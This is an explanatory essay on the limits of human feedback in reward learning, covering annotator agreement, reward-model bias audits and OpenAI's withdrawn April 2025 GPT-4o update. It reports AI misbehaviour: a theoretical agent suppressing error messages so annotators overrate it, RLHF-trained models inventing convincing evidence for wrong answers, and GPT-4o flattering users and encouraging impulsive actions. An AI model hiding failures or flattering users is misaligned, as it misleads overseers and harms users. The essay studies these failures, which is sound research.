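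Rare hazards are a problem even when they are easy to see. If a robot does something dangerous in one out of every 1,000 clips, there is a 38% chance that 960 randomly chosen clips contain no example of it. The reward model then has no evidence about how bad the hazard is. Developers can stage or simulate dangerous events, but this only improves coverage of hazards they have thought of. They can also set a fixed limit on speed or force instead of learning that part of the reward from people.

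### The time that robot comparisons take

Recording and comparing 960 clips takes one day under generous assumptions. If each comparison uses two new 30-second clips, a robot needs a minute to record them and an annotator needs a minute to watch them. If the robot records one pair while the annotator watches another, they can complete 480 comparisons in eight hours, which provide at most 60 bytes of information. This leaves no time for thinking, breaks or resetting the scene. If a reset takes 30 seconds per clip, the robot needs two minutes per pair and the total falls to 240 comparisons.

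An annotator may need just as long to read two written answers, but a language model can produce thousands of pairs in parallel. Recording one pair of clips for each of InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 reward-model prompts would take one robot 69 eight-hour days, or ten robots about a week. Adding robots reduces the time in proportion, so recording is expensive but not structurally limited.

Developers can also reuse recordings. The 960 clips from one day form 460,320 possible pairs, so annotators could compare each clip with several others. But reuse adds no recordings of new behaviour, and the policy needs these if its motions have changed from those in the old clips.

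Comparisons of real robots therefore tend to be few. *RoboArena* (2025), a system for testing finished policies, collected 612 comparisons of seven policies across seven universities. For each, an annotator ran two policies back to back in matched conditions. *RoboColosseum* (2026) proposes reserving real-robot trials mainly for pairs of policies whose order is still uncertain. Ranking seven policies is a much smaller task than learning a reward for every motion a robot might make, although a trial used for ranking may need more careful preparation than a training clip.

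### What annotators cannot see

More comparisons do not help if they all omit the same information. Suppose a robot packs fruit while annotators watch on video. With a gentle grip, it drops 10% of the fruit and damages none of the rest. With a hard grip, it drops 2% but bruises 30% of the rest under the skin. If sound fruit is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the gentle grip averages 0.90 per fruit and the hard grip 0.69. Annotators who assume that everything in the box is sound will value the grips at 0.90 and 0.98. Training then favours the hard grip, however many labels they provide.

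Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, develop a general theory of this problem. In their model, an annotator sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and compares the expected values of two rollouts under that belief. With unlimited labels, ordinary RLHF learns the value that each rollout appears to have. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

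Deceptive inflation and overjustification both describe ways the policy that looks best to annotators can differ from the one that is truly best. In deceptive inflation, annotators overestimate the best-looking policy by more, on average, than the truly best one, and it also looks better to them. In overjustification, they underestimate the best-looking policy by less than the truly best one, but its true value is lower because it loses real value by making its work visible. The hard grip is a case of deceptive inflation.

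Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these must occur if the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. This follows from the formula, because a policy with a higher apparent value and a lower true value must have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always give the annotator the same view. It also applies to direct preference optimisation.

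Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrates the two failures with a child who has to clean the house (*RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview by Daniel Filan). Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is repeatedly carrying a broom through the living room so that the parents see it while trying to watch television. Emmons stresses that the definition of deception does not depend on an AI's intentions or its understanding of people. Trial and error is enough to produce the behaviour.

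The main example in Lang and colleagues' paper is an agent that installs a graphics driver and may then try to install a second program. The total reward is 1 for installing the driver alone and 11 for installing both. If the second installation fails, the total is −4, or −5 if the agent has also suppressed the error message. The annotator sees only a log. If only the driver appears in the log, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure. "Suspicion" in the table is the probability that the annotator assigns to a hidden failure, and the values are averages calculated from the paper's formulas.

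| Chance that the second installation works | What the agent does | True value | Apparent value at 10% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stops after the driver | 1.0 | 0.4 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Tries, with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Tries, with errors hidden | 3.0 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 20% | Stops after the driver | 1.0 | 0.4 | −4.4 |
| 20% | Tries, with errors visible | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
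| 20% | Tries, with errors hidden | −1.8 | 2.5 | −1.3 |

When the second installation has a 50% chance of working, a trusting annotator teaches the agent to hide errors, and training produces the right behaviour only if the annotator's suspicion exceeds 83%. When the chance is 20%, no level of suspicion produces the right behaviour. Below 83% the agent hides its errors, and above 83% it attempts a bad installation in full view, because stopping would look like a cover-up to the annotator. In this second case, telling annotators to be more suspicious would replace deceptive inflation with overjustification.

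Lang and colleagues show that a learner can sometimes recover the true values by correcting for what annotators cannot see, but that this can fail even with unlimited labels and a perfect model of the annotator's beliefs. In the installation example, a successful attempt produces the same log whether or not the agent has suppressed errors. The labels determine only an average value for these two cases, so they are compatible with a reward that strongly favours suppression. In simulated tests, a learner that modelled the annotator's beliefs found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though the researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck.

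Such a correction also requires knowing what annotators believe, and their beliefs may differ. Nor do people form beliefs about every detail of a complicated environment, although the theory assumes they do. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead represents a belief as a set of strengths for relevant features. It proves that the ambiguity disappears if the annotator's beliefs across all observations vary enough to account for every combination of features that can occur.

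The more direct remedy is to show annotators more, such as the full log, a second camera angle or a force reading, although they need more time to examine the extra evidence. A second angle might have exposed the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp its object. Partial observation is a structural limit on human feedback only where no available view distinguishes real success from apparent success, because extra labels cannot supply that information.

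## Studies of annotators: who they are, how often they agree and what misleads them

The theoretical results describe annotators with a few probabilities, such as the chance that they prefer an answer that agrees with the user. Studies of real annotators most often report an agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same answer. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

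### How often annotators agree

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that the annotators who produced its training labels agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI had screened these annotators for agreement with its researchers. Annotators hired from the same vendors without that screening agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so screening did not produce a more uniform group.

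*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early Anthropic paper on chat assistants, is often cited for a lower agreement rate of about 63%. This is how often crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on about 320 comparisons. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present it as agreement among the annotators and contrast it with OpenAI's figure, but the two rates measure different things. Anthropic's researchers also suspected the sample was poor, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

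Researchers also disagree with each other. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons between summaries and about 80% of the easiest. When they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed on about 95% of them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even among annotators who understood the task in similar ways.

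Many studies correct for chance, often with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If annotators choose each of two answers equally often, 72.6% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.45, and 63% agreement gives 0.26.

Experts disagree too. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. They agreed 71.4% of the time, and a version of kappa for several annotators, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.43. Agreement was highest on law and regulation (0.50) and lowest on the arts (0.35). Scores for single answers can be less consistent. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers assessed 900 chatbot responses.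 Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.32 between one worker and the average of the others.

Annotators sometimes disagree about whether the difference between two answers matters, rather than about which answer is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and could declare a tie. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator declared a tie and the other preferred one answer. When both preferred an answer, the average kappa was 0.68, which corresponds to about 84% agreement if they choose each answer equally often.

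People also disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. Their choice stayed the same in only 17 of the 29 cases where their first preference had been slight, and in 34 of the other 46. The sample is small, but the result fits the earlier finding that many labels don't reflect a stable preference. This inconsistency also means that two annotators can disagree without having different values.

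The highest recent figure depends on filtering. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a kappa of 0.89 for a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, using a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. They collected three to five labels per comparison on a scale from −3 to 3, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if those three still differed by more than two points. They attribute the high figure to this processing, strict recruitment and quality control. The figure covers only the labels that remained, so it doesn't measure how often the annotators disagreed before filtering.

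### What agreement says about bias

High agreement does not rule out a shared bias. Suppose two answers are equally good but 90% of annotators choose the longer one. Two annotators would then agree 82% of the time, while two unbiased annotators would agree 50% of the time. A developer who measured quality by agreement would prefer the biased group.

Agreement can also rise because annotators adopt the developers' standard. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes 70 full-time crowdworkers who labelled answers as harmful or harmless. At first they and the researchers disagreed about whether an incorrect answer could be harmless and how a chatbot should approach topics such as gun control. Over two months of stricter criteria and checks, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The annotators may have made fewer mistakes, or they may have learned the researchers' position on contested questions. If their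 job was to report what the public thinks, only making fewer mistakes would be an improvement.

Raw agreement is especially uninformative about rare problems. Suppose two annotators each flag five of 100 answers as dangerous, but never the same ones. They agree on 90% of answers, yet their kappa is slightly below zero. *PairPref* (2026) notes that agreement on the common category in its own labels does not establish agreement on the exceptions.

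An agreement rate does not set a firm ceiling on how well a model can predict the labels. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats its 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound, which would be right if experts either all agreed on a pair or split evenly. But if 83% of experts preferred the same report in every pair, two experts would agree about 72% of the time, and a model that always chose the majority's favourite would match 83% of their labels. Three labels per pair are too few to tell these cases apart. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts, which is enough to show roughly how opinion is distributed.

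Detecting a bias that annotators share requires an outside standard or a different group of people. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same annotators who trained it, because they may reward peculiarities the model has learned from them.

### Who the annotators are

Developers have published little about their annotators' backgrounds. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and 19 answered a voluntary survey. About half of the respondents described themselves as Southeast Asian. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Around three-quarters were under 35, none were 65 or over, and nearly 90% had a university degree. Since 22% of 19 respondents is about four people, the survey is too small to support Lodoen and Orchard's claim that half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi.

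InstructGPT's researchers tested whether their results depended on particular contractors. They divided the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on the labels of four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the preferences of annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of the preferences of annotators in the group left out. The models therefore generalised well within this workforce, but the test provides little evidence about people whom OpenAI would not have hired.

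Anthropic recruited US workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and later hired others through the freelancing site Upwork. It selected them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. At one stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. With so few people, one prolific worker's habits can affect a noticeable share of the labels.

More recent datasets draw on far more people. Wang and colleagues used over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, but most of the labels still came through one vendor. Its annotators tended to call one answer clearly better, while another vendor's annotators, hired for multilingual tasks, gave more hedged judgements. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Because nationality, language, vendor and task varied together, the comparison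 cannot isolate the effect of culture.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was designed to make it easier to compare people. Its 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations with language models and scored 68,371 responses, about 46 per participant. Every score is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can examine disagreements instead of averaging them away. The dataset includes samples that match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants from elsewhere were English-speaking crowdworkers, who may not be typical of their countries. The dataset also focuses on value-laden and culturally controversial subjects, so groups could differ more on them than on everyday requests.

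*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites work by Sap and colleagues in which annotators' identities and beliefs influenced which texts they labelled toxic. It also cites Santy and colleagues, who found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. These results show that recruitment can affect labels, but whose labels are right depends on the annotators' intended role.

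### Answers that mislead annotators

Factual questions have a clearer standard for detecting errors. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work, although they could have discovered this by opening the links.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could detect a model's wrong answers before and after it was trained with RLHF. They recruited 35 people through Upwork to judge answers about long passages, and ten students with Python experience to judge programs. The Upwork annotators had three minutes to read a passage, a question and a model's argument for one of two answers. The students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. Annotators in both tasks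 earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and did not tell annotators which model had written an answer. RLHF barely improved correctness, but annotators approved more answers and made more mistakes. The last column below covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Annotators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
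|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Annotators used the full three minutes on reading questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF, so lower effort does not explain the change. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the annotators' own tests. The programming result needs cautious interpretation, however, because its reward did not come from human labels. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

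Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training setup caused much of the effect. They found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The policy received a version cut so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

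Training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only this one setting and did not repeat the human study. They found that about a third of the prompts in the programming task were cut short, but doubted that this explained most of the effect.

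Wen's team replied to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that truncation is common outside the largest laboratories, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long texts. That is a reasonable way to study poor supervision, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence about RLHF in general, because a developer who gives the policy and the reward model the relevant text may get a different result.

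The critique does not undermine the measurements of people. Even before RLHF, annotators approved 41–47% of the wrong reading answers in the last column. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which is too long to read normally in three minutes. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. People could therefore judge these questions, but not in the time the experiment allowed. This supports the budget objection more than the claim that human judgement has an absolute ceiling.

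An answer can mislead people even without any deception by the model. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or in agreement with them. The order of the answers seems to matter less. In the dataset from Wang and colleagues, the average preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so annotators did not noticeably favour the first or second answer. They could still have favoured answers for their length or formatting, since those features can occur in either position.

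Annotators may also pass the work to a language model. Wang and colleagues let annotators search the internet but prohibited language-model tools. We can't tell from the ban alone how often annotators broke it. If many did, their labels could agree closely but reflect the model's preferences instead of their own. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, for example, tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it.

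### Beliefs about what an agent can do

Annotators may judge a clip correctly and still give a label that leads to bad behaviour. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a car that can take a short road beside a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a car trained to prefer it may drive imperfectly and go over the edge. Suppose the reward is 10 for arriving by the short road, 6 for arriving by the long road and −100 for falling. The short road is better only if the car falls less than about 3.6% of the time. An annotator who overestimates the car's skill will prefer the wrong road even after seeing everything in the clip.

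To test whether such beliefs affect labels, the researchers showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving safely, others a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing, and a control group neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips that showed faster or more cautious driving, all of it legal. Participants who had watched the crash preferred caution more than those who had watched safe driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the control group.

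The researchers collected data from 259 people but analysed only 46 per group, after applying attention checks and randomly removing participants to balance the groups. They also used only answers given with extreme confidence. The experiment shows that a vivid demonstration can shift preferences, but it does not measure how wrong annotators' beliefs usually are.

In a separate simulation, an agent crossed a grid with a goal and two cliff squares. When half of its moves were random, its average return was −7.4 if the simulated annotator knew this and −8.5 if the annotator assumed perfect control. But when 10% of moves were random, labels from the annotator who assumed perfect control gave the better result. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling annotators about an agent's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour as training proceeds.

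### Stress as a possible source of bias

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that sustained distress makes annotators favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The paper includes a plan to test this hypothesis but has no data yet. Its evidence is indirect and comes mainly from content moderators, who repeatedly view disturbing material under heavy workloads with little support. It is still unknown whether people who compare chatbot answers face similar conditions, and whether those conditions change their choices.

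A large workforce might provide less independent evidence than its size suggests. In one illustration from the proposal, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 under shared conditions, and the judgements of people in the same group have a correlation of 0.1. They provide about as much information for estimating an average as 48 independent annotators. The correlation is assumed, because nobody has measured it for RLHF annotators.

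*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes five predictions. The most direct is that the longer annotators are exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer answers that validate the user. Testing this requires companies' records of individual annotators. The planned pilot would instead check whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable, by comparing how three public versions of one language model answer 200 prompts. It could not show that stress caused any difference between the versions, which would require data on the annotators or a controlled experiment on their working conditions.

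## Tests of finished reward models and evidence from deployed chatbots

A policy learns from the reward model's scores, so a bias in the labels matters only if it affects those scores. Researchers can audit for this by changing one attribute that should not affect the score, such as the text's dialect or the user's gender, and comparing the scores before and after. Everything else stays the same, so any change in the score must come from that attribute.

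An audit of a reward model can change either the answer or the prompt. When it changes the answer, both scores are for the same prompt, and the difference between them is directly relevant to training. Scores for different prompts are harder to compare, because fitting the Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt.

### Dialect

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) audited 17 reward models for bias against African American Language. Many Black people in the United States and Canada speak this variety of English, which has its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and used software to rewrite the prompts and answers in the dialect. The software followed rules that native speakers had checked.

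On average, the models picked the better answer about 78% of the time in the original text and 74% of the time in text rewritten in the dialect. Every model did one to seven percentage points worse on the dialect, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a model correctly picked a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. When the question was rewritten as "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the model picked the answer that supplied a PIN.

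Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the two versions of each answer. All 17 models favoured the mainstream version, with effect sizes (the average difference divided by its spread) from 0.44 to 1.03. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, most of them tweets, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured the dialect and two had no significant preference.

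The rewriting rules may explain some of this discrepancy. Speakers of the dialect rated texts produced by one of the two sets of rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The reward models may therefore have penalised awkward writing as well as dialect. But the human-written texts had no prompts and did not resemble chatbot answers, so they are not a clean test either.

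Whether a lower score for dialect is a bias also depends on what users want. The models gave higher scores to replies in standard English even when the prompt was in African American Language, but Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one that used standard English. If most speakers share that preference, the reward models' scores for these replies match what users want. The loss of accuracy is easier to interpret, because users need the better answer whichever dialect they write in.

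### Opinions and stereotypes

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whose opinions reward models favour by giving seven public models multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. The models scored every possible reply to each question. Elle converted each model's scores into percentages, as if the model were a population answering the survey, and used a scale from 0 to 1 to measure how similar they were to the answers of 60 demographic groups.

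Overall similarity depended more on the reward model than on the group. On a second dataset, PRISM, similarity to all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. The ranking of the groups was more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. The models were most similar to people from the American South with less formal education. This is surprising because Santy and colleagues found that language models lean towards college-educated people.

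The similarity measure may account for part of the ranking. Suppose a reward model gives "yes" and "no" the same score, which counts as a 50–50 split. Its similarity is 0.9 to a group that splits 60–40, but only 0.6 to a group that splits 90–10. A reward model that gives every answer the same score would therefore be rated as more similar to groups whose members disagree with each other. This fits Elle's finding that groups with more extreme political views ranked low.

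Tests for stereotypes gave less consistent results. One of the models, UltraRM, was among the most accurate on questions that tempt a reader to blame someone because of their religion, race or other group. On another test, which offered a stereotype, its opposite and an irrelevant sentence, UltraRM preferred the stereotype for every demographic group. Some other models showed no preference among the three options, even though one was irrelevant, so their lack of bias on this test may simply mean that they did not understand the text.

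Elle also added a description of a demographic group to the prompt to test whether the scores would move towards that group's opinions. The effects were small, and most models matched the group better without the description. Developers therefore cannot rely on such a description to make a shared reward model represent different people. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so newer models may respond differently.

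### Statements of identity

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added short statements such as "I am a woman." to the start of answers. They trained their own reward models on public datasets, including one of paired Reddit comments in which the comment with more upvotes counts as the better answer. Their main example is a reward model based on Llama 2 and trained on data from a legal advice forum.

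When two answers were otherwise identical, this model preferred the one with "I am a woman." to the one with "I am a man." in 90% of cases, and to one with no statement in 99%. Such figures can exaggerate a bias, because a score difference of just 0.01 can decide between otherwise identical answers. Kumar and colleagues therefore also added the statements to pairs of different answers and measured how often the model still picked the one that Reddit users had preferred.

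| Added to the better answer | Added to the worse answer | Model picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 79% |
| "I am a woman." | Nothing | 88% |
| Nothing | "I am a woman." | 61% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 85% |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | 70% |

The statement outweighed the difference in quality for a substantial minority of pairs. Statements of race had similar effects. Adding "I am black." to only the worse answer reduced accuracy by 15 percentage points.

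The direction of the bias depended on the dataset. Reward models trained on Reddit comments favoured women over men, usually favoured black people over Hispanic and white people, and scored answers without a personal statement lowest. Those trained on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers tended to favour white people over black people, and scored answers without a personal statement highest. Kumar and colleagues suggest that such a statement looks out of place in a machine's answer.

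This audit is better evidence that reward models respond to irrelevant text than that chatbots will discriminate. Chatbots rarely claim to be a man or a woman, and training cannot reinforce text that a policy never writes. The bias was easy to reduce. Kumar and colleagues added copies of the training examples, inserted randomly chosen statements into the copies and kept the original labels, which taught the reward model that the statements were irrelevant. Adding statements then changed its accuracy much less, and training with statements about gender also reduced the effect of statements about race. The method requires developers to know which kind of irrelevant text to add.

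### The same answer for different users

Prompts more often mention who the user is. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the person described is black or white, or a woman or a man. They used 1,737 pairs for which the difference should not matter, such as requests for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and Skywork, a recent public reward model, scored each answer under both versions of the prompt. The researchers kept only answers whose wording suited both versions, so the two scores were for the same text.

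Answers scored an average of 0.24 points higher when the prompt described a white person rather than a black person, and also when it described a man rather than a woman. If every answer to a prompt receives the same bonus, the bonus cancels out in training, even though it looks like favouritism.

A smaller effect does not cancel out. Answers that the language model had written for men gained 0.38 points when the prompt described a man, while answers it had written for women gained only 0.09. The reward model thus gave answers a relative advantage under the prompt they were written for, even though the answers did not mention gender. If one answer of each type had exactly these gains and the starting policy treated both users alike, the formula for the best policy at β = 0.1 would make the odds of giving the answer written for men rather than the one written for women about 18 times as high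 for a man as for a woman. The gap for race was smaller, at 0.33 against 0.15.

Demir and colleagues then trained a small language model against the same reward model. The language model began with little demographic bias because they had first fine-tuned it on conversations that did not refer to people. Ordinary training made its answers more helpful but also increased the differences between groups. The most successful alternative penalised the language model when its answers for one group scored better than its answers to the same prompt for the other. This slowed the growth of the bias but did not prevent it.

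The results depend on an AI model's judgement, for each pair, of whether the demographic details were irrelevant. The model followed a policy that the researchers had developed with experts, but the researchers acknowledge that such classifications can be disputed. When the details do matter, for example in assessing a health risk, a good reward model should encourage answers tailored to the user.

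### Where the bias comes from

An audit shows that the scores are biased but not why. The annotators may be prejudiced. Mire and colleagues suggest that accuracy is lower on African American Language partly because the training data contain little of it. If so, more labels on texts in the dialect could improve accuracy even if the annotators stayed the same.

Kumar and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the preference data from that of the underlying language models. Before preference training, they asked each language model which of two answers was better. The models had different biases. For example, Flan-T5-Large preferred "white" to "Hispanic", and Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After training on Reddit data, all of them favoured "woman", and their preferences about race became more alike. This is good evidence that the data shaped the bias, but the labels came from upvotes,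 so the result may not hold for people hired to compare answers. It also doesn't rule out an effect of pretraining, since *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports that reward models based on Llama and Gemma favour different values even after identical preference training.

Some of the labels do not come from people. UltraRM learned partly from answers that GPT-4 had rated, and Skywork's developers describe their data as a product of "human-AI synergy". A stereotype in UltraRM's scores could have come from GPT-4, from people's labels in the rest of its data or from the text used to first train the underlying model. An audit of such a model therefore tests the whole process that produced it, not just the human judgement involved.

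### Length and style in public votes

Comparison sites provide more direct evidence about people's choices. Visitors ask a question, read answers from two chatbots and vote for the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. On the best-known site, LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), chatbots that wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers seemed to have an advantage. The group that ran the site, LMSYS (2024), therefore added style to the formula:

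log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + sum of (weight × difference in style feature).

The features were the answer's length and the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. If voters like long answers whichever chatbot wrote them, the weight on length accounts for that preference, and the strengths compare the chatbots as if their answers had been equally long.

A later analysis, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emojis and emotional tone to the style adjustment. The weight on length was 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headings. Between equally strong chatbots, a one-unit difference in the length feature would turn a 50–50 split of votes into about 56–44. After the adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral style, rose.

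These weights come from observed votes, not from an audit that lengthened answers while keeping their content fixed, so they do not prove that voters were wrong to prefer long answers. A longer answer may explain more, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality along with the padding. The adjustment also misses any superficial feature that the formula leaves out. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival site that also adjusts for loading time, which could affect a vote without being part of the answer.

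Reward models have similar preferences. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, tested five strong reward models and found that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier attempts to remove them. They also found a bias towards the styles of particular language models. The public and reward models both favour length, which is consistent with the bias objection but does not establish that one preference caused the other.

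### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added users' approval to the reward for an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and then withdrew the update. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For the April update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and trained it on fresher data.

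Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of prompts and gave the new model to a small share of users. The model did well on the automated tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the model.

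*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reported that users in the trial had preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss that problem.

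OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

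OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its fuller account, it added that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. For example, suppose the main reward gives a flattering answer −1 and users' ratings give it +2. If the main reward has 90% of the weight and the ratings have 10%, the total is −0.7 and training discourages flattery. If the weights shift to 60% and 40%, the total is +0.2 and training encourages flattery, although neither reward has changed.

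This account is too narrow to show that human feedback in general makes chatbots sycophantic. The ratings came from users judging replies to their own messages, which is where Shapira and colleagues expect sycophancy to be worst. Unlike hired annotators, these users had no instructions about what to reward. OpenAI also says that the main reward had been working against flattery.

The ratings were probably not the only cause. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and said that several changes may each have contributed, but it did not publish a test that added them one at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic. OpenAI did not introduce the new reward until the April update, so the March version's excessive sycophancy must have had another cause.

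Users' preferences also influenced which model was released. In *A/B testing*, a company gives different versions of a product to different users. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares this to a step of reinforcement learning. The company proposes a change, measures how users respond and keeps the change only if the metrics improve. Repeated often enough, this could select for flattery even if no reward in training favoured it. Removing the thumbs-up data would then solve only part of the problem.

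After the episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when the metrics looked good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company also scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores in the reward when training GPT-5. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

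These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the model may have done well partly because it had trained on a similar score. Even so, a fall of this size counts against the idea that sycophancy is inherent to training on a learned reward. On a related problem, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update reduced undesirable responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

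Some users disliked the change and described GPT-5 as colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5%. If OpenAI's standard is what users choose, GPT-5's reserve is an error that more user feedback would correct. But users' votes and return visits are an unreliable measure if the standard is their long-term welfare.

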